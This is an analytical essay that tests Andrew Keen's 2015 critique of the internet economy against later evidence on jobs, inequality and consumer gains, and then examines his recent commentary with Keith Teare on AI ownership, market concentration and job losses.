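US unemployment was 5.7 per cent in January 2015, the month the book came out, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By February 2020 it had fallen to 3.5 per cent, about the lowest in fifty years. It jumped to nearly 15 per cent in the first months of the pandemic, then fell back to 3.6 per cent by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, employers had added about 13 million jobs since January 2015.

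This is strong evidence against a "structural unemployment crisis". Structural unemployment should have persisted as the economy recovered, but employers kept hiring for years. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job also rose, from about 77 per cent in early 2015 to more than 80 per cent in early 2020, so unemployment didn't fall just because people stopped looking for work. Much of the joblessness that Keen saw was probably left over from the 2008–2009 recession.

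Amazon has also turned out to be a poor example of a company that needs few workers. It had about 154,000 employees at the end of 2014 and 1.56 million at the end of 2024. By its own annual accounts, it went from roughly 17 employees per $10 million of revenue to 24, despite inflation. The comparison is rough, because Amazon bought the grocery chain Whole Foods in 2017, and because its revenue includes only its fees on goods that other companies sell through its site, while its staff pack and deliver many of those goods. But the change was the opposite of what Keen predicted. These figures don't show how many people other retailers would have employed without Amazon, which is also the weakness of the 2012 estimate he used.

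Low unemployment is weak evidence that people who lost good jobs found equally good ones. The official survey counts anyone who did at least one hour of paid work during the survey week as employed. A former Kodak technician who drives for Uber on Saturdays therefore counts as employed, even if his income has fallen. If he retires early, the unemployment figures no longer include him.

Steven Davis and Till von Wachter measured these losses in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011). They followed the earnings of American men who had held their jobs for several years before losing them in mass layoffs. Even when national unemployment was below 6 per cent, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the long run. When it was above 8 per cent, they lost 2.8 years. Most of these layoffs had nothing to do with the internet, but there is no obvious reason why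 workers displaced by the internet would lose less.

In some occupations the internet's effect is fairly plain. The Pew Research Center counted about 71,000 newsroom employees at American newspapers in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020, as readers and advertisers moved online. The loss of about 40,000 jobs was a disaster for local journalism but small nationally. By comparison, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), attributed between 2 million and 2.4 million lost jobs to Chinese imports from 1999 to 2011. There is no accepted estimate of total jobs lost to the internet.

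Keen's claim of an unemployment crisis was wrong for the years before generative AI. His complaint that insecure "tasks" were replacing secure jobs is more plausible, but it concerns the quality of work and needs different evidence.

### Inequality

Economists disagree about how much the top 1 per cent's share of US income has grown. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, in *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), estimated that the share before tax rose from about 11 per cent in 1980 to 20 per cent in 2014. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), put it at only about 14 per cent in 2019. They estimated that the share after taxes and government benefits was about 9 per cent, hardly more than in the early 1960s.

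Both teams start from tax returns, but a large part of national income never appears on them, so the teams have to estimate who received it. A major part of this missing income is what people hide from the tax authorities. Piketty, Saez and Zucman distribute much of this hidden income in proportion to reported income, which gives a lot of it to the rich. Auten and Splinter rely on audit studies and give more of it to everyone else. Piketty, Saez and Zucman reply that auditors often miss evasion at the top, so this approach understates it. The teams also disagree about retirement income and public spending, and the dispute isn't settled.

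The timing may matter more to Keen's argument than the level. Even in the series that shows the larger increase, most of the rise came before 2000, when many Americans were not yet online and neither Facebook nor Uber existed. Neither series shows much further rise between 2015 and 2019, although the large platforms grew enormously in those years.

David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), found that pay rose fastest for the worst-paid workers after the pandemic. By their estimates, which vary between versions of the paper, this undid between a quarter and two fifths of the growth since 1980 in the gap between high and low wages. Employers were short of staff, and young workers without degrees could leave for better-paid jobs. The finding concerns ordinary wages, so it doesn't contradict Keen on the fortunes of the very rich, but it suggests that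 wage inequality can fall in a digital economy when workers are scarce.

Researchers do attribute a large share of the earlier rise in wage inequality to technology. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo concluded that automation accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016. They meant industrial robots, other specialised machinery and software that took over routine tasks. Most of this technology can work without network effects or an internet connection. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld, in *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2011), attributed a third of the growth in wage inequality among men, and a fifth among women, to the decline of unions between 1973 and 2007. We can't add these percentages or subtract them from 100, because the studies measure different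 things and the causes interact. For instance, a factory owner may find it easier to automate where the union is weak.

So Keen's milder claim, that the internet compounds inequality, is still disputed, but it seems plausible to me. The evidence does not support calling the internet "the central reason" for inequality.

### What consumers gained

Philips complained that Keen ignored consumers' gains, and economists have since tried to measure them. Free services are hard to value because they have no price. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked each participant a single question, such as whether they would give up search engines for a year in exchange for a certain sum. By varying the sum across thousands of people, they found the amount at which half would take the money.

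In 2017 the median payment people said they would accept to give up search engines for a year was $17,530, compared with $322 for social media. These choices were hypothetical, but in a separate experiment on Facebook the researchers told participants they would pick some of them at random, pay them and check that they stayed off the site. The median payment needed to give up Facebook for a month was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

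The search figure is more than a quarter of what a typical American household earned that year, so it can't be taken as the amount people would actually pay. Still, even a small fraction of it would be a large benefit that income statistics mostly leave out. That counts against Keen's claim that the digital revolution makes most people poorer, though free search doesn't replace a journalist's lost salary.

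Such gains don't refute Keen's complaint about power, because the experiments measure the value of having any search engine, not of having Google dominate the market. Someone might want thousands of dollars to give up searching but very little to change search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and a third then chose to keep it.

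The high price people put on access to social media may reflect the network effect. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Many of them used the app partly because the others did. Keen was wrong to leave consumers' gains out of his account of living standards, but people can value a service highly and still have good reason to object to the power of the company that runs it.

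## What does Keen say about AI, and how much of it comes from the 2015 book?

Keen's next book, *How to Fix the Future* (2018), was already partly about AI. Roberts (2018) reports in *How to Take the Internet Back From the Tech Companies* that Keen describes how an explosion in artificial intelligence could soon wipe out humanity. But the book is more hopeful than the 2015 one. Keen points out that people have tamed harmful technologies before, such as dangerous American cars and mills that ran on child labour, and he visits Estonia, Singapore and Brussels to see how governments might do it again.

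Mahajan (2019), in *Andrew Keen on How to Fix the Problems Technology has Created*, asked Keen about the book's five tools: regulation, innovation, consumer activism, citizen engagement and education. Keen still wanted antitrust law, data protection and proper taxation, but he now said regulation on its own "will fail". Europe, for instance, also needed companies that could compete with the American giants, he said. This improves on his 2015 remedies, because stopping a large company from abusing its position doesn't by itself create a rival. Roberts found few specific proposals in the book, though Keen does call for a serious discussion of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

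The book's main idea is "More's Law", named after Thomas More, who wrote *Utopia*. It is a pun on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keen means that people are responsible for shaping their future and shouldn't treat the course of technology as inevitable, though he has sounded less sure of this since.

### Keen On and Keith Teare

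Most of Keen's comments on AI since then come from *Keen On*, an interview show he started in 2010 and now publishes almost daily. Most weeks he discusses technology news with Keith Teare, a British-American entrepreneur who co-founded the news site TechCrunch and writes the newsletter That Was The Week. Teare is optimistic about AI, and the two often argue about it.

The show notes mix Keen's opinions with other people's. According to Keen's notes, the legal scholar Tim Wu warned that platforms such as Google and Amazon were turning people into digital serfs. The scientist Gary Marcus attacked the people Keen calls "AI barons" in his summary of Marcus's book, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly told Keen that he feared the winner-take-all economics of AI. Keen often sympathises with these guests but doesn't always agree with them. When the novelist Ewan Morrison predicted an "AI winter", a collapse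 of interest and investment, Keen replied that there was already too much capital and technology for that.

### Who will own the "AI factories"?

In October 2024 Keen and Teare warned that a single company might own the whole AI stack, from chips and data centres through models to the products people use. Keen compared the stack to a house. In the internet boom, companies like Cisco did the plumbing and companies like Amazon dealt with customers, but OpenAI or Anthropic might build everything from the foundations to the carpets.

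This is a different kind of monopoly from the one in the 2015 book, where Keen feared one dominant company in each market, such as Google in search and Uber in taxis. Here he feared a single company dominating every layer. Network effects can explain dominance in one market but not really dominance across layers, because a company doesn't get better at making chips when more people use its chatbot. It might use chatbot profits to pay for chipmaking, but that advantage comes from wealth rather than network effects.

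By June 2025 Keen's main dispute with Teare was over abundance, the prediction that AI and automation will make goods so cheap that people no longer need to work for a living. Teare thought that either a few people would own everything or everyone would prosper, depending on what people chose to do. In *Everything Is Possible, Nothing Is Inevitable*, Keen denied that there were two possible paths. He wrote that unless somebody found a concrete way to redistribute the wealth, abundance would probably benefit "the few who own the technology". This is a gloomier view of human choice than More's Law, and Teare's position is now closer to the one Keen held in 2018.

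A few weeks later, in his starkest forecast, Keen said that tens of millions of people would lose their jobs and careers to AI over the next couple of decades, and that most of them wouldn't find other work. He called the age of abundance a myth and expected the "existential moment" for ordinary people around 2030. He gave no source for the numbers, and the two dates make his forecast hard to prove wrong, since job losses spread over twenty years could still be small in 2030.

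In another episode Keen asked Teare, "Who will own these AI factories?" Teare's preferred answer was to tax automated production at up to 98 per cent and share out the money. At that rate, the government would collect $49 billion from a company's $50 billion profit, or about $144 for each of 340 million Americans. To pay everyone $20,000 a year, it would have to tax almost $7 trillion of profit, well above what all American companies earn today. Teare expects goods to become much cheaper, so people might need less than that. But if competition pushes prices down close to the cost of production, it will also shrink the profits he wants to tax.

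Keen replied that most people like having jobs and don't have hobbies to retire to. A tax can replace their wages, but it doesn't give them something to do all day. Both men also expected companies like Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to lead the transformation and governments to follow, so it is unclear who would impose a 98 per cent tax on those companies.

In 2026 Teare moved from taxes to shares, proposing a "Human Wealth Fund", modelled on Norway's sovereign wealth fund, to which every important AI company would give some of its equity on behalf of all citizens. In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, Keen called Teare's question about ownership "the right one" but thought the fund unrealistic, partly because it would require cooperation from executives who loathe each other. In *Universal Basic Capitalism*, he wondered whether such dividends were just trickle-down economics. He was more favourable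 when David Sacks, a technology investor, spread a rumour that OpenAI had offered the US government a 50 per cent stake in such a fund, writing in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!* that this, if true, "would change everything".

A public stake in AI wouldn't necessarily give the public any control. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that two proposals for one don't specify who would sit on the fund's board, whether its shares would carry votes or how the money would reach households. If the shares had no votes, Americans would receive some of the income while the same executives made the decisions. That would address Keen's complaint about inequality but do little about his complaint about power.

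Keen has offered little in place of these schemes. Teare suggested an "Institute of the Future" in which politicians and technology executives would agree on a plan. Keen said in *D-Day for AI* that he preferred new political parties, but he didn't say what they should do. By August he was mostly attacking Teare's position. Teare was asked three times what government should do while AI destroyed working-class jobs, and finally said "Allow it to happen". Keen answered in *Let Them Eat Intelligence* that the former workers would lack wages, healthcare and housing.

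### Ownership or escape

Keen worries mainly about who owns and controls AI, and much less about AI systems escaping human control. In *That Sounds Incredibly Boring* (May 2026), he rejected both the promise of mass abundance and the fear that AI would wipe out civilisation, and complained of "ridiculous hysteria". He wrote that AI was one chapter in history and that most people, optimists and doomers alike, were probably wrong about it, so his own forecast for 2030 presumably calls for caution too.

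Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the American military use the company's best technology for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Teare objected that a supplier shouldn't set government policy. Keen was more sympathetic, according to *Is Anthropic Wrong?* (2026), and saw the refusal as a political stand against President Trump. This dispute, too, was about which people should decide how to use AI.

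He took the other danger more seriously in September 2026, after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for AI development to slow down. Teare said it was "fantastical" to imagine AI obtaining the biological or nuclear weapons it would need to threaten humanity. Keen replied that the September 11 attacks had been fantastical too (Keen, 2026, *Shut Up or Shut Down?*). But he soon returned to economics, arguing that the American economy depended so heavily on AI investment that nobody would shut anything down without a catastrophe first.

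### What carries over from 2015

Keen's show notes have listed *The Internet Is Not the Answer* among his books, but he doesn't say there that his view of AI comes from it. The connection is an inference from arguments he repeats. He comes closest to making it himself when discussing free services. In February 2026, Altman defended advertising in ChatGPT by saying that many people couldn't afford Anthropic's products, and Keen called this "an old argument" from the Web 2.0 age. In *Who Owns Intelligence?* he added that whatever Silicon Valley gives away turns out to be very expensive.

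Keen's argument about data has changed least. In 2015 he said that people who posted photographs and stories were working unpaid for companies that sold advertising. In the AI version, companies build their models from what people have written and made, then charge those people for the result. Teare compared this to bottling the world's water and selling it back, although he approves of private companies doing this. Keen borrowed the image and asked whether anyone wanted "free plastic bottles of intelligence".

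The argument about network effects, by contrast, applies poorly to AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a contract gains almost nothing from the other people using it. Switching can also be easy. Teare told Keen in the February episode that he had used Anthropic's models "forever" and had moved to OpenAI's the day before. He had also made separate versions of his newsletter with three different AI systems. More users may still help a company improve its models, much as past searches help Google, but that is a weaker advantage than Facebook gets from having its users' friends on the site.

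In 2015 Keen complained that anyone could enter but hardly anyone could win. The cost of entry is now a much bigger obstacle, and few newcomers can afford it. In February 2026 he noted that Google had committed $185 billion to AI investment for the year and Amazon about $200 billion.

High costs limit the number of companies, but they don't necessarily leave only one. Suppose models and data centres cost each company $20 billion a year, and each customer pays $100 a year more than it costs to serve them. A company then needs 200 million customers to break even, so a market of a billion customers has room for five companies. If the annual cost rises to $50 billion, there is room for two.

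The argument about workers has changed most. In the 2015 book, jobs disappear because customers move from a company with many employees to one with few. AI could remove jobs even at companies that keep all their customers, because their managers can buy software that does the work. This doesn't require a monopoly, since fierce competition among AI companies would make their products cheaper and give employers more reason to replace people with them. So Keen could be wrong about concentration in AI and right about jobs, or the other way round.

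### Is AI winner-take-all?

Keen has given different answers on whether AI is winner-take-all. *Whoosh! That Really Was a Week in Tech* (Keen, 2026), an episode from 7 February, was subtitled "Winner-Take-All AI and the Trillion Dollar Selloff". But in the conversation he called AI a "wacky race" with a new leader every week. According to Keen, Teare thinks nobody is winning because it isn't a race at all. The subtitle may refer to AI companies taking business from older software firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose shares had just fallen sharply. The notes to one of Keen's 2025 episodes include the takeaway that the AI race "Isn't Winner-Take-All", because the market seems big enough for several giants, but it's unclear whether that was his view or Teare's.

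The race has had more than one leader. In the same 2025 episode, Teare speculated that OpenAI would soon be worth $10 trillion and Anthropic half as much. Keen reports in *Anthropic Trounces OpenAI with Its Papal Pivot* that by the following spring Anthropic was ahead, at $900 billion to OpenAI's $730 billion. These valuations are investors' guesses about future profits and a poor measure of market share. In June 2026 Fortune still described such companies as loss-making, whereas a company with a secure monopoly would normally be profitable. But only companies with very rich backers can survive large losses for long, so the losses also help keep newcomers out.

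Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide more competition. The best are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months, though Teare put the gap at about a year. In February he credited one of them, Kimi K2.5, with introducing teams of cooperating AI agents before OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer who can get nearly the same performance from a free model won't pay much more for a closed one. In *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, Keen recounts Teare's claim that Chinese laboratories learned to train cheaply by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If so, open-weight models may hold down prices without displacing the companies whose models they are trained on.

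Some of the rivals also share owners and suppliers. Evans (2025), in *26 October 2025*, reports that Google owned at least 14 per cent of Anthropic and had agreed to supply it with up to a million AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Amazon was also an investor, and Anthropic used its chips and Nvidia's. A 14 per cent stake in a company worth $900 billion is worth $126 billion, although later funding rounds may have reduced Google's share. Google still gets some of the benefit when Anthropic takes one of its customers.

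This fits Keen's general worry about concentration but not his prediction about the stack. He named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that might own every layer, but Anthropic was getting its chips from three other companies. Google comes much closer to owning every layer, with its own chips, data centres, models and search engine. So far a handful of companies dominate the most advanced AI, and no single one has taken the market. It could still become a winner-take-all market under Frank and Cook's definition, which allows for a few winners, if those companies end up with most of the profit.

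### Are jobs vanishing?

The old reply to Keen is that customers spend what they save on other things, which creates new jobs. That reply is weaker against AI, because AI might do the new work too. A person who loses a job as a bookkeeper can retrain as a paralegal, but a company may prefer to use AI for both. The reply still holds if there is plenty of work that people do better than AI, or that customers want a person to do. Keen assumes there won't be enough. He wrote in July 2026 that economists "agree" AI will eliminate vast numbers of jobs, probably within the decade, but economists don't agree on that.

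The evidence Keen has given on his show is thin. In June 2025 he wrote that AI was already forcing teachers, journalists and lawyers into retirement, but he offered no figures. In February 2026 he pointed out that US job openings had fallen to a five-year low in December. A shortage of openings hurts graduates looking for a first job more than people already in work, so it could do a lot of damage even without mass layoffs.

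But openings were already falling when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They had reached a record early that year, as employers rehired after the pandemic. Interest rates were rising, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily. AI may have become a larger cause since then, but a national total doesn't show how much of the fall is due to AI.

The drop in vacancies is still far from the crisis Keen predicts, in which tens of millions of people lose their careers. According to Keen, Teare argues that AI creates lots of jobs, at least in the short term. Keen's forecast runs for another two decades, so it could still come true, but his similar diagnosis in 2015 was wrong. The evidence for him would be stronger this time if white-collar hiring stayed weak through a strong economy, and if the losses were mostly in occupations where AI already does much of the work.
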